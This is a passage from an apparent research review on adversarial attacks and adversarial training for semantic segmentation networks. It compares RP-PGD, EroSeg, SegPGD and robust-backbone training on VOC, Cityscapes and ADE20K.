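Over a ten-step attack, the true region's weight falls from 0.95 to 0.50, the boundary region's rises from 0 to 0.45, and the false region's stays at 0.05. The false region's weight is 0.17 throughout a three-step training attack, but only 0.005 in the 100-step attacks that Zhang and colleagues used to choose the schedule.

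The boundary region is supposed to stop flipped pixels from reverting, but RP-PGD gives its pixels the same weight that SegPGD gives any misclassified pixel. If a pixel does revert, RP-PGD gives it less weight than SegPGD would, for example 0.30 instead of 0.70 at the seventh of ten steps. The main difference from SegPGD is therefore the low weight of the false region. This may explain why the regions alone bring no visible improvement. Using only the regions, RP-PGD cut the mIoU of a PSPNet trained against three-step PGD on VOC to 9.8%, while Gu and colleagues reached 9.7% with SegPGD on a network trained in the same way.

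RP-PGD gains more from its second part, which attacks the network's internal features. For each class, the attacker averages the feature vectors of the true-region pixels that the network assigns to that class. The average is the class's prototype. The attack then tries to make the prototypes of different classes point in the same direction, by raising their average cosine similarity:

$$L_P = \frac{1}{\text{number of pairs}} \sum_{\text{pairs } (c,\,c')} \cos(P_c, P_{c'})$$

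Suppose features have only two components, and the prototypes are (4, 1) for "horse" and (1, 4) for "cow". Their cosine similarity is 8/17, or 0.47. If the attack moves them to (3, 2) and (2, 3), the similarity rises to 12/13, or 0.92, which makes the two classes much harder for the last layers to distinguish.

RP-PGD adds the two losses together, weighting the region loss by 0.75 and the prototype loss by 0.25. On the adversarially trained PSPNet, attacking with the prototype loss alone left 26.2% mIoU. The region loss alone left 9.8%, and adding the prototype loss lowered this to 7.7%. The attack was weaker when the prototypes included pixels from the other two regions.

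### Training with RP-PGD

Zhang and colleagues trained PSPNet and DeepLabv3 on VOC and Cityscapes, using the same mixed-batch set-up as Xu and colleagues. They also used ADE20K to test RP-PGD as an attack. The table shows mIoU in percent under PGD100 for each attack used in training.

| Network and dataset | Training steps | PGD | SegPGD | CosPGD | RP-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, VOC | 3 | 13.9 | 14.5 | 13.6 | 18.7 |
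| | 7 | 17.0 | 19.2 | 19.7 | 23.1 |
| PSPNet, Cityscapes | 3 | 4.0 | 13.0 | 12.0 | 18.6 |
| | 7 | 22.8 | 23.1 | 20.6 | 26.0 |
| DeepLabv3, VOC | 3 | 16.9 | 18.2 | 18.0 | 22.8 |
| | 7 | 19.1 | 23.1 | 20.3 | 28.1 |
| DeepLabv3, Cityscapes | 3 | 6.7 | 15.2 | 13.9 | 22.7 |
| | 7 | 21.2 | 25.3 | 22.2 | 29.9 |

RP-PGD is best in every row, by 2.9 to 7.5 points over the next-best method. The clean scores are about the same for all four methods, so RP-PGD does not seem to worsen results on ordinary images.

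The comparison is less controlled than it looks. Zhang and colleagues say they averaged seven runs of each experiment, but their PSPNet scores for PGD and SegPGD training match those of Gu and colleagues to the second decimal. New training runs would not reproduce the scores so exactly, so these baselines almost certainly come from the older paper. For DDC-AT under PGD100, Zhang and colleagues report 13.6% on VOC and 5.3% on Cityscapes, while Gu and colleagues measured 10.5% and 13.0%. Scores for the same method can thus differ by three to eight points between research groups, about as much as RP-PGD gains over SegPGD.

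A transfer test also shows that the white-box scores overstate robustness, as one did for DDC-AT. Zhang and colleagues computed RP-PGD perturbations on a PSPNet and applied them to a DeepLabv3 trained with three-step RP-PGD. The DeepLabv3's mIoU was 15.1% on VOC and 16.7% on Cityscapes, compared with 22.8% and 22.7% under white-box PGD100. RP-PGD training still had the best score of the five methods in the transfer test.

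Zhang and colleagues conclude that training with three steps of RP-PGD works about as well as training with seven steps of SegPGD. Under PGD100, this holds on VOC, where the differences are about half a point or less. On Cityscapes, however, three-step RP-PGD is 4.6 points worse for PSPNet and 2.6 points worse for DeepLabv3. It looks better only under short attacks, such as ten-step PGD, where it leads by eight points on PSPNet.

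CosPGD is a stronger attack than SegPGD on a normally trained network, but training with it gives worse results in seven of the eight rows above. In *FSPGD*, Park, Park and Shin (2025) attacked a normally trained PSPNet on VOC for 20 steps, which left 7.7% mIoU with PGD, 5.4% with SegPGD, 1.8% with CosPGD and 0.4% with RP-PGD. CosPGD may train worse networks because the order changes as a network becomes robust. In the tests by Croce and colleagues, SegPGD did more damage than CosPGD to adversarially trained networks. If so, what matters in training is how strong an attack is against a partly robust network, which is hard to judge from its results on normally trained ones.

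### EroSeg: starting from uncertain pixels

Song and colleagues published the EroSeg attack and its training method, EroSeg-AT, in January 2026. They argue that earlier attacks sort pixels by whether the network classifies them correctly and ignore how confident it is. EroSeg starts with correctly classified pixels whose highest class probability is below a threshold. These are the easiest to flip, and many lie along the edges of objects. Because a network labels each pixel partly from its surroundings, flipping these pixels should also make nearby pixels easier to flip, even where the network is more confident.

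The threshold rises at every step t:

$$\tau_t = 1 - (1-\tau_0)\,e^{-\beta t}, \qquad \tau_0 = 0.8,\; \beta = 0.8$$

The threshold is 0.91 at the first step, 0.96 at the second and 0.98 at the third. A three-step attack therefore includes a correctly classified pixel with a confidence of 0.85 from the first step and one with 0.95 from the second, but never includes one with 0.99. After seven steps the threshold exceeds 0.999 and excludes only the most certain pixels.

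This makes EroSeg close to masked cross-entropy, which also excludes misclassified pixels. EroSeg's threshold removes pixels the network classifies correctly with high confidence as well, but cross-entropy already gives each of those little weight. The threshold can still matter when an image has very many such pixels, because their small weights add up.

EroSeg also multiplies the loss by 0.7 for foreground pixels and by 0.3 for background pixels, after a test in which attacking only the foreground did more damage than attacking the whole image. It treats class 0 as background, which suits VOC, but class 0 on Cityscapes is usually road, so the rule may just give road pixels less weight.

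Song and colleagues trained the same two architectures on the same two datasets and compared five training attacks. EroSeg-AT had the highest mIoU under each of their three test attacks, Carlini-Wagner, PGD10 and PGD20. With three training steps, it averaged 30.9% over all settings. Song and colleagues compare this with 28.7% for existing methods, which is the average of the other four methods. The best of those, RP-PGD, reached 29.8%, about one point below EroSeg-AT. Song and colleagues do not report repeated runs, so a difference of this size could be due to chance.

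The tests are also too short. EroSeg-AT networks lost 8 to 13 points of mIoU between 10 and 20 steps of PGD, so the attack was still improving rapidly when it stopped. A small step size may have made this worse. Song and colleagues list α = 0.001 without defining it, but α usually means the step size. If it does here, a three-step training attack moves each colour value by at most 0.8 units on the 0–255 scale. If the tests used the same value, 20 steps move it by at most 5.1 units, although the radius allows 8.

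EroSeg-AT's training objective adds the loss on each clean image to the loss on its attacked version. It therefore shares the main feature of the mixed-batch recipe, whose networks collapsed under stronger attacks. EroSeg-AT also keeps unusually good clean scores. With three training steps, DeepLabv3 on VOC reached 73.5% mIoU on clean images, compared with 76.2% after normal training. These scores are a reason to test EroSeg-AT further, since Halmosi and colleagues found that networks with near-normal clean scores were usually not very robust.

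### Gains that shrink in the next paper

Song and colleagues also trained networks with SegPGD and RP-PGD, so their results serve as a partial replication. The table shows how many points of mIoU training with each attack gained over training with PGD, measured under PGD20. The original DeepLabv3 figures for SegPGD are the ones Zhang and colleagues list, which apparently also come from the 2022 paper.

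| Network and dataset | Training steps | SegPGD, original | SegPGD, Song and colleagues | RP-PGD, original | RP-PGD, Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, VOC | 3 | +3.4 | −0.4 | +7.5 | +2.2 |
| | 7 | +2.7 | −0.9 | +6.2 | +2.1 |
| PSPNet, Cityscapes | 3 | +7.9 | +1.8 | +12.3 | +1.8 |
| | 7 | +0.8 | −4.7 | +4.1 | +0.2 |
| DeepLabv3, VOC | 3 | +0.2 | −0.6 | +4.7 | 0.0 |
| | 7 | +5.5 | −0.6 | +11.2 | +0.9 |
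| DeepLabv3, Cityscapes | 3 | +5.3 | −2.6 | +10.7 | +0.3 |
| | 7 | +4.3 | −1.9 | +8.7 | +2.7 |

SegPGD's average gain of 3.7 points becomes a loss of 1.2 points, and RP-PGD's gain falls from 8.2 points to 1.3. EroSeg gains an average of 2.2 points in the same tests, but only its inventors have measured this gain.

The replication does not cleanly refute the older papers. The normally trained networks of Song and colleagues score about 60% on clean Cityscapes images, compared with 74% in those papers, so the training or the image processing must differ. Very small steps in training could also hide real differences between the attacks. Still, each new method performs best in the paper that introduces it, and researchers naturally choose settings more carefully for their own method than for the others, so an advantage of one or two points in such a comparison is weak evidence that the method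 is better.

### Attacking the features alone

Park and colleagues' attack, FSPGD, compares feature vectors from a middle layer and doesn't use the network's output. One part of the loss pushes the features at each location away from those of the clean image. The other part reduces the similarity between locations that have similar features in the clean image, such as two cars in the same street. The attack begins with the second part and gradually shifts to the first.

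FSPGD is designed for attackers who have no access to the target network, and the tests of its value in training also used perturbations computed on other networks. The labels in the results table are unclear, but on the most natural reading, a PSPNet trained with FSPGD had an mIoU of 53% to 55% on VOC under every transferred attack. Networks trained with PGD, SegPGD, CosPGD or RP-PGD had 37% to 42% under those four attacks and 19% to 28% under FSPGD.

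A second experiment in the same paper makes the result hard to interpret. In it, a PSPNet with standard adversarial training scored 58% to 60% under transferred FSPGD attacks, more than the FSPGD-trained network. The two experiments probably used different training settings, and the paper gives no clean scores for the networks in the first. DDC-AT networks scored 66% to 73% in the second experiment, but the released DDC-AT networks score almost zero under strong white-box attacks, so a good score under transferred attacks is poor evidence of robustness.

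### Why a good attack loss can be a bad teacher

Croce and colleagues had the strongest attack losses of any group that trained its own networks. They tried adversarial training with these losses (Jensen-Shannon, masked cross-entropy and class-balanced masked cross-entropy) but report no improvement over cross-entropy, and they trained all their published networks with plain PGD. They give no figures, so readers cannot tell whether the other losses did slightly or much worse.

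They say this was to be expected, because the properties that make the Jensen-Shannon loss good for attacking make it bad for training. The loss gives little weight to pixels that the network already mislabels, which lets an attack concentrate on the others. But in training, the pixels that the network gets most wrong are the ones it most needs to correct.

At a true-class probability of 0.01, the Jensen-Shannon gradient is about 43 times weaker than that of cross-entropy, and at 0.0001 it is more than 2,000 times weaker. A network trained with the Jensen-Shannon loss would hardly learn from its worst mistakes, which the attack constantly produces. Masked cross-entropy would be even worse, because misclassified pixels would contribute nothing. Early in training, when the decoder's weights are still random and most pixels are misclassified, the network would learn only from the few it classified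 correctly.

This argument applies to the loss used to update the weights. SegPGD-AT uses its special weighting only to find the perturbation and then trains with ordinary cross-entropy, so the argument does not apply to it. Croce and colleagues do not say whether they changed the loss in the attack, the weight update or both, but their explanation suggests that they changed it at least in the weight update.

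It is less clear whether a segmentation loss should help when only the attack uses it. The theory behind adversarial training assumes that the attacker maximizes the same loss that the trainer minimizes. If the trainer minimizes cross-entropy but the attack maximizes the number of wrong pixels, the attack can find a perturbation with a lower cross-entropy than the worst case.

A network could learn more from a segmentation attack than from plain PGD even if the segmentation attack reaches a lower loss. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that PGD makes five pixels of a ten-pixel image badly wrong, with a true-class probability of 0.001, and leaves the other five correct at 0.9. A segmentation attack makes eight pixels moderately wrong at 0.2 and leaves two correct at 0.6. The total cross-entropy is 35.1 after PGD and 13.9 after the segmentation attack, so PGD found the worse perturbation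 as measured by the training loss. But the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to a pixel's true-class score cannot exceed 1 in magnitude. Summed over the ten pixels, these magnitudes come to 5.5 after PGD and 7.2 after the segmentation attack, which also spreads the correction over more pixels. Only experiments can show whether the higher loss or the larger, more widely spread gradient matters more in practice.

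### The comparison under strong attacks

Halmosi and colleagues provide the most informative experiment so far. They trained PSPNet and DeepLabv3 with either three-step PGD or three-step SegPGD, attacking every image in the batch and keeping the other settings the same. They then tested the networks against their ten combined attacks at 8/255. The table gives class-wise mIoU and pixel accuracy in percent.

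| Network and dataset | Training attack | Clean mIoU | mIoU under attack | Pixel accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, VOC | PGD | 24.3 | 5.4 | 39.3 |
| | SegPGD | 23.3 | 5.9 | 46.2 |
| DeepLabv3, VOC | PGD | 24.7 | 5.7 | 46.2 |
| | SegPGD | 24.2 | 6.2 | 48.0 |
| PSPNet, Cityscapes | PGD | 32.7 | 16.4 | 51.5 |
| | SegPGD | 31.2 | 20.3 | 69.8 |
| DeepLabv3, Cityscapes | PGD | 34.8 | 15.7 | 48.4 |
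| | SegPGD | 33.3 | 20.7 | 68.8 |

SegPGD training gives better results under attack in all four cases. On Cityscapes it adds four to five points of mIoU and 18 to 20 points of pixel accuracy under attack, but lowers clean mIoU by about 1.5 points. The much larger gain in accuracy suggests that most of the additional correct pixels belong to large classes such as road. On VOC the gain in mIoU is only half a point, but both kinds of network miss most objects there even without an attack, so there are few correctly segmented objects to lose under attack.

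The advantage on Cityscapes also holds under attacks not used in training. On DeepLabv3, the SegPGD-trained network has the higher image-wise mIoU under PAdam-CE, PAdam-Cos, Jensen-Shannon and both masked losses. With mixed batches, all the networks scored close to zero, so the choice between PGD and SegPGD made no practical difference. Halmosi and colleagues consider the share of attacked images in the batch the most decisive factor.

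The experiment appears to include one training run per setting, and its networks reach only a third to a half of the clean mIoU of normally trained ones. It also tests only SegPGD with three steps, and a longer PGD attack in training might close the gap. The results are modest evidence that training on a better attack helps, at least on Cityscapes when every training image is attacked. The papers that introduced RP-PGD and EroSeg do not make this comparison, so it is unknown whether training on either attack gives more robustness to strong attacks than training on PGD.

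## Which training choices give robustness that survives strong attacks?

All the networks that keep a substantial share of their correct labels under strong attacks were trained fully adversarially, with every image in the batch attacked. On VOC and ADE20K, the best of them were also trained on five-step attacks and started from a backbone that already resisted attacks on ImageNet. Croce and colleagues varied the number of attack steps, the training time and the starting backbone in controlled comparisons. Nobody appears to have isolated the effect of the training radius, and the evidence on architecture is limited.

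### Attacking every training image

Halmosi and colleagues ran the best-controlled test of batch composition. They trained PSPNet and DeepLabv3 with three-step SegPGD, once on batches of clean and attacked images and once on attacked images only, with all other settings the same. For PSPNet on Cityscapes, training only on attacked images raised class-wise mIoU under their ten attacks at 8/255 from 0.01% to 20.29%, but lowered clean mIoU from 59.71% to 31.19%. On VOC, the gain under attack was only about six points. The pattern was the same with DeepLabv3 and with PGD training.

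Halmosi and Jelasity found in 2023 that a network becomes robust only if it is trained exclusively on attacked images, and that this training lowers its accuracy on clean images.

Both studies compare only batches in which half or all of the images are attacked. Attacking 80% or 90% of the images might keep more clean accuracy without losing the robustness, but Halmosi and colleagues left this question open. No one seems to have combined mixed batches with a robust backbone and then tested the result with strong attacks.

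Training only on attacked images is not enough to make a network robust. Croce and colleagues trained a UPerNet with an ordinary backbone this way on VOC for 50 epochs, using two-step PGD at a radius of 4/255. Under SEA at the same radius, its mIoU was 0.1%. Its clean mIoU was 77.4%, compared with 77.2% for a normally trained UPerNet, so it performed much like a normal network on both clean and attacked images.

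### Starting from a robust backbone

The remedy that Croce and colleagues propose is robust initialization, which they call PIR-AT (Pre-trained ImageNet Robust Models adversarial training). It works as follows:

1. Take an ImageNet classifier that someone has already trained adversarially at a radius of 4/255, and use it as the backbone.
2. Attach a decoder with random weights.
3. Attack each batch with two or five steps of PGD, using cross-entropy, a radius of 4/255 and a step size of 0.01.
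4. Update the network on the attacked images, then attack the next batch.

Their ordinary adversarial training differs only in the first step, where it uses a normally trained classifier instead of a robust one. For ConvNeXt-T, their smaller ConvNeXt backbone, the normally trained classifier labels 80.9% of clean ImageNet images correctly and none under attack at 4/255. The robust classifier labels 72.7% of clean images correctly and 49.5% under the same attack.

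Starting from a backbone adversarially trained on ImageNet may help because features that survive an attack are hard to learn and ImageNet provides more data for learning them. It has more than a million images, while the VOC training set used by Croce and colleagues has 8,498. A network with an ordinary backbone has to replace its fragile features using only the smaller dataset.

The table shows the mIoU (%) of the VOC UPerNets on clean images and under SEA. An epoch with k attack steps counts as k + 1 units of computation, so an epoch of normal training counts as 1.

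| Backbone | Attack steps | Epochs | Computation | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 150 | 77.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 150 | 75.9 | 60.8 | 21.0 | 2.4 |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 900 | 76.3 | 59.6 | 16.6 | 0.1 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 300 | 73.1 | 59.0 | 28.2 | 4.7 |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 300 | 75.2 | 64.9 | 34.6 | 5.5 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 1,800 | 75.5 | 64.8 | 35.1 | 5.1 |

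Using a robust backbone, taking five attack steps or training for 300 epochs is enough to raise the failed network's mIoU at 4/255 from almost nothing to about 60%. At 8/255, five steps give 28.2%, the robust backbone 21.0% and the longer training 16.6%, so stronger attacks in training seem to matter most for robustness beyond the training radius. With a robust backbone, going from two steps to five adds 4 points at 4/255 but almost 14 at 8/255.

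On VOC, a robust backbone adds about 6 points at both radii and 2 points on clean images when networks are trained with five attack steps for 50 epochs. But an ordinary backbone catches up after 300 epochs. The published scores therefore show that robust initialization saves time, but don't establish whether it raises the level a network can eventually reach. Answering that would require scores for a robust backbone trained with five steps for 300 epochs. Croce and colleagues trained such a network and call it their most robust when they show its output, but they give no scores for it.

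They also list only one trained network for each setting. That is enough to establish a gap of 60 points, but a gap of half a point, such as 34.6% against 35.1%, could be due to chance.

### The same choices on ADE20K

On ADE20K, Croce and colleagues tested a UPerNet and a Segmenter. Each cell gives pixel accuracy, then mIoU, in percent.

| Network | Backbone | Steps | Epochs | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
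|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet | Ordinary | 2 | 128 | 73.4 / 36.4 | 0.4 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| UPerNet | Robust | 2 | 128 | 72.0 / 34.7 | 45.9 / 15.1 | 5.9 / 1.9 |
| UPerNet | Ordinary | 5 | 128 | 68.0 / 26.1 | 52.2 / 12.8 | 24.6 / 3.3 |
| UPerNet | Robust | 5 | 32 | 68.8 / 25.2 | 56.2 / 13.7 | 30.6 / 5.0 |
| UPerNet | Robust | 5 | 128 | 70.5 / 31.7 | 55.5 / 17.2 | 26.4 / 4.9 |
| Segmenter | Ordinary | 5 | 128 | 67.7 / 26.8 | 49.0 / 11.1 | 25.1 / 3.1 |
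| Segmenter | Robust | 5 | 32 | 68.1 / 26.0 | 55.5 / 14.2 | 34.2 / 5.3 |
| Segmenter | Robust | 5 | 128 | 69.1 / 28.7 | 55.3 / 14.9 | 33.3 / 5.3 |

Two-step training from an ordinary backbone also fails on ADE20K, and this time training length probably doesn't explain the failure. The network processes about 2.6 million images in 128 epochs, roughly as many as in 300 epochs on VOC, where two-step training worked. Whether a weak training attack is enough therefore also depends on the dataset. Results from classifiers don't reliably carry over to segmentation either. According to Croce and colleagues, two-step training for 50 epochs is enough to make ImageNet classifiers robust.

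At 128 epochs and five steps, the robust backbone raises mIoU at 4/255 by 4.4 points for UPerNet and 3.8 for Segmenter. It also raises clean mIoU by 5.6 and 1.9 points, respectively.

Longer training has mixed effects when the backbone is already robust. Going from 32 to 128 epochs raises the UPerNet's clean mIoU by 6.5 points and its mIoU at 4/255 by 3.5, but lowers its pixel accuracy at 8/255 from 30.6% to 26.4%. Segmenter's pixel accuracy at 8/255 also drops slightly. One possible explanation, still untested, is that extra training teaches the network to recognize more of the rare classes but loses some of the robustness the backbone gained on ImageNet.

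### What the savings leave out

Croce and colleagues write that robust initialization cuts training time up to sixfold on VOC and fourfold on ADE20K. On VOC, they compare 50 epochs from a robust backbone with 300 from an ordinary one. With two attack steps, the shorter training gives the more robust network at every radius, and with five the two networks are about equally robust. On ADE20K, they compare 32 epochs with 128. The shorter training again gives a more robust network, but clean mIoU is almost a point lower for both architectures.

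Neither figure includes the computation needed to make the backbone robust. Croce and colleagues take robust backbones from earlier work and say that obtaining them therefore requires no extra computation. The saving holds for anyone who can do the same.

A group that had to train its own backbone would need to train about 20 VOC networks before the compute saved matched the compute used on the backbone. ConvNeXt-T was adversarially trained on ImageNet for 300 epochs with two-step attacks. At about 1.28 million images per epoch, that took about 1.15 billion forward-backward passes. Cutting five-step VOC training from 300 epochs to 50 saves about 12.7 million passes per network. Each VOC crop has about 4.5 times as many pixels as a standard ImageNet input, so this saving is equivalent to roughly 57 million ImageNet passes.

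Some backbones take less compute to train. For their larger VOC network, which uses ConvNeXt-S, Croce and colleagues chose a backbone with only 50 epochs of two-step training on ImageNet, and the result was about as robust as the smaller network. By the same estimate, training about four networks from such a backbone would save as much compute as the backbone took to train. These figures are rough because they ignore the decoder and the compute for ordinary ImageNet training, which both methods need in some form.

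### Is a robust backbone enough by itself?

The closest published test suggests that using a backbone that already resists attacks does not remove the need for adversarial training on the segmentation data. In *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024) started from DINO, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images. They fine-tuned it with DeACL, which keeps the network's features for an attacked image close to those for the clean one. Then they trained a single linear layer on these features to label the pixels.

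The table gives mIoU in percent at 8/255. The feature attack tries to change the backbone's features as much as possible, and SegPGD attacks the final labels. Both use 20 steps.

| Dataset | Backbone | Clean | Feature attack | SegPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K | Ordinary | 27 | 1 | 1 |
| | DeACL | 24 | 14 | 1 |
| Cityscapes | Ordinary | 45 | 6 | 6 |
| | DeACL | 36 | 31 | 3 |
| VOC | Ordinary | 56 | 6 | 0 |
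| | DeACL | 51 | 30 | 2 |

The fine-tuning protects against the kind of attack used in training, but hardly at all against attacks on the predicted labels. An attacker who can follow gradients through the linear layer can flip its decisions without changing the features much.

This does not settle what would happen with the backbones of Croce and colleagues. The DeACL backbone was weak even for classification: Kowalczuk and colleagues measured only 2% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, whereas the ConvNeXt-T classifier keeps 49.5% on ImageNet, though at half the radius. Croce and colleagues do not report a direct test, which would train a segmentation network on clean images, starting from one of those stronger classifiers.

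### How much does the architecture matter?

Trained on VOC for 50 epochs with robust backbones and five attack steps, the PSPNet of Croce and colleagues reaches 47.7% mIoU at 4/255 and 11.2% at 8/255, while their smaller UPerNet reaches 64.9% and 34.6%. This difference cannot be attributed to the decoder, because the backbones, optimizers and learning rates also differ. The PSPNet uses a ResNet-50, an older backbone whose robust version classifies 35.0% of ImageNet images correctly at 4/255, compared with 49.5% for the UPerNet's ConvNeXt-T. Testing a PSPNet decoder on a ConvNeXt backbone would help separate these effects.

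Results from Halmosi and colleagues suggest that the decoder matters less. Their PSPNet and DeepLabv3 networks used the same type of backbone and the same training recipe, and their class-wise mIoU scores under attack were within a point of each other. However, all these networks were much less robust than the UPerNets, so the decoder might still make a difference in more robust networks.

On ADE20K, the ranking of UPerNet and Segmenter depends on the attack radius and the metric. After 128 epochs of training from robust backbones, UPerNet leads by 2.3 points of mIoU at 4/255. At 8/255, Segmenter labels 33.3% of pixels correctly and UPerNet 26.4%, although Segmenter has a less robust backbone on ImageNet and only 26 million parameters to UPerNet's 60 million. The two models again differ in decoder, backbone and optimizer.

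Larger backbones have helped only a little. On VOC, replacing ConvNeXt-T with ConvNeXt-S raises mIoU under SEA from 64.9% to 66.0% at 4/255 and from 34.6% to 36.4% at 8/255. The gain disappears under the ten attacks of Halmosi and colleagues at 8/255. On ADE20K, the gain is 0.7 points at 4/255. The VOC comparison may understate the benefit of size, because the larger backbone had shorter adversarial training on ImageNet.

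Comparisons between research groups mix up even more choices. The table sets out three adversarially trained PSPNets on VOC, all with a ResNet-50 backbone.

| | Xu and colleagues | Halmosi and colleagues | Croce and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked share of the batch | Half | All | All |
| Attack steps in training | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Training radius | about 8/255 | about 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Backbone | Ordinary | Ordinary | Robust |
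| Clean mIoU | 66.7% | 24.3% | 68.9% |
| mIoU at 8/255 | 0.06% | 5.4% | 11.2% |
| Pixel accuracy at 8/255 | 0.5% | 39.3% | 50.6% |

The scores in the first two columns come from the ten combined attacks on whole images, and those in the third come from SEA on cropped images. Even so, the third network does far better than the second on clean images, and it also does better at 8/255, although it was trained at only half that radius. Its advantage could come from the backbone, the two extra steps, the smaller radius or the learning rate. Croce and colleagues lowered the learning rate to 0.0005 because they changed the batches and the backbone, while Halmosi and colleagues kept the original mixed-batch recipe's rate of 0.01.

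### The price in clean accuracy

A network can become robust on VOC with little loss of accuracy on clean images. The normally trained UPerNet of Croce and colleagues scores 93.4% pixel accuracy and 77.2% mIoU, and the robust version trained with five attack steps scores 92.7% and 75.2%, though another table in the same paper gives 75.9% mIoU for the robust network. Halmosi and colleagues measured a loss of 0.4 points of class-wise mIoU for this network and 1.9 for the larger one.

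The same recipe reduces accuracy much more on ADE20K. Pixel accuracy falls from 75.5% to 70.5%, and mIoU falls by almost a quarter, from 41.1% to 31.7%. Two-step training from a robust backbone loses 6.4 points of mIoU instead of 9.4, but leaves the network with almost no robustness at 8/255. The drop may be larger on ADE20K because many of its classes look alike. If fine texture distinguishes "field" from "earth", a network that learns to ignore easily altered details loses information that would help tell them apart.

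The PSPNets that Halmosi and colleagues trained only on attacked images lost by far the most accuracy on clean images. Compared with normal training, PGD training cut their clean class-wise mIoU by about two-thirds on VOC and by half on Cityscapes. Training only on attacked images does not always cause such a large loss. The UPerNet that Croce and colleagues trained this way, with five attack steps and starting from an ordinary backbone, lost 4 points. The PSPNets' doubled training radius, older backbone and unchanged learning rate are all plausible reasons for their larger loss, but no experiment separates these effects.

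Training with more attack steps tends to reduce accuracy on clean images. When Song and colleagues went from three to seven steps of PGD in training, clean mIoU fell from 59.2% to 54.6%, averaged over their two architectures and two datasets, while the average under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 17.4% to 21.4%. With their own training attack, EroSeg, the clean average fell from 62.3% to 59.3%, and the average under attack rose from 19.4% to 23.8%. The gains under attack are uncertain because the test attack is short, but this does not affect the clean scores.

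### Does a missing trade-off mean a weak test?

Halmosi and colleagues argue that making segmentation networks robust lowers their clean accuracy, as it usually does for image classifiers. Early segmentation defences seemed to avoid this loss. They conclude that these defences only appeared robust because of weak attacks or unsuitable scores, since networks with near-normal clean scores are not very robust when tested properly.

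A clean score close to that of normal training is a good warning sign that a network will fail under strong attacks. Most of the twelve mixed-batch networks tested had such scores, and all twelve collapsed. The two-step UPerNet that Croce and colleagues trained on VOC also matched normal training on clean images, and it had no robustness at 4/255.

A network can gain substantial robustness with little loss of clean accuracy. In measurements by Halmosi and colleagues, the smaller robust UPerNet lost 0.4 points of clean mIoU and still labelled 71.8% of pixels correctly under all ten of their attacks, which a weak test cannot explain. They point to its low image-wise mIoU under attack, but the scoring of absent classes may explain part of that. Its class-wise score also falls by more than half, so the network is far from fully robust, but it is much more robust than others with the same clean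 score.

The ablations also show that clean accuracy and robustness can improve together, because a poorly trained network has room to improve on both. In five-step training, replacing an ordinary backbone with a robust one improved both scores on both datasets, with every architecture on which Croce and colleagues tested the change. The trade-off reappears when training is already good. With a robust backbone on ADE20K, moving from two steps to five lowers clean mIoU by 3.0 points and raises mIoU under attack at 4/255 by 2.1 points. Some clean accuracy is also lost before segmentation training, since the robust ConvNeXt-T classifier is 8 points less accurate on clean ImageNet images than the ordinary one.

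### The best scores and the newer recipes

The table lists the strongest published results under combined attacks, with pixel accuracy first and mIoU second, in percent. All are upper bounds.

| Dataset | Network and training | Test | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | UPerNet with ConvNeXt-S, robust backbone | SEA | 89.1 / 66.0 | 71.0 / 36.4 |
| ADE20K | UPerNet with ConvNeXt-S, robust backbone | SEA | 56.8 / 17.9 | 28.7 / 5.4 |
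| ADE20K | Segmenter with ViT-S, robust backbone | SEA | 55.3 / 14.9 | 33.3 / 5.3 |
| Cityscapes | DeepLabv3, fully adversarial SegPGD | Ten attacks | Not reported | 68.8 / 20.7 |

No result from 2025 or 2026 clearly improves on these. In 2025, *SemSegBench & DetecBench* still used the robust UPerNet as its example of what adversarial training can achieve, and concluded that segmentation methods are far from reliable under attack. EroSeg-AT, from 2026, does not use a robust backbone, and its paper tests it only with short attacks.

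Two other recipes from 2025 avoid adversarial training of the whole network. *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2025) repaints separate segments of the training images in other styles, so that the network relies less on texture. Under the single-step FGSM attack, SegFormer networks trained this way dropped to about 80% of their normal Cityscapes accuracy and stayed there as the radius grew. This plateau is weak evidence of robustness, because a larger radius gives the attacker more options and a single step may fail to use them. Under a targeted attack, the most robust of these networks kept about 70% of its normal accuracy.

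*Robustness Tokens* (2025) leaves a large pretrained transformer, DINOv2, unchanged and adds a few learned tokens to its input. It reports that white-box attacks then do much less damage to both classification and segmentation. The training makes the features resist perturbation, much as DeACL does, so the method should be judged by how well the network withstands long attacks that target the pixel labels directly. Comparing it with the robust UPerNets would require running SEA on both at the same radius.

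Several obvious experiments remain to be done. Croce and colleagues suggest that unlabelled data, synthetic data and adversarial changes to the weights during training, which have made classifiers more robust, might also help segmentation. No one has yet published a Cityscapes network that combines a robust backbone with fully adversarial training and has been tested with combined attacks, although Cityscapes is the dataset closest to the driving systems that researchers cite as a reason for this work.

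## Do the trained networks withstand other kinds of attack?

Robust segmentation networks withstand most attacks created using other networks, but they lose nearly all their robustness when the perturbation radius is three times the one used in training. There seem to be no published tests of these networks against visible patches, blur or fog. Certified segmentation proves robustness instead of measuring it, but only for perturbations that are much smaller overall.

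### Attacks made on another network

An attacker who cannot see a network's weights can compute a perturbation on another network, the source, and apply it to the target. Early results suggested that this seldom works for segmentation. Xie and colleagues computed DAG perturbations on a fully convolutional network with a VGG backbone, an older design without shortcut connections between layers. On VOC, these perturbations lowered the mIoU of a DeepLab network with a ResNet-101 backbone only from 76.1% to 74.0%. They lowered the mIoU of a DeepLab with a VGG backbone from 70.7% to 45.2%, so a similar backbone made the transfer much easier. Xiao and colleagues suggested that networks use a pixel's surroundings in different ways, so a perturbation that fools one network may fail on another.

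The small size of the early perturbations was probably another reason. DAG stops once its target pixels are misclassified. The perturbations that Xie and colleagues made on the VGG network changed a pixel's three colour values by only about 0.7 units combined, on the 0–255 scale. Later attacks could change each colour value by up to 8 units.

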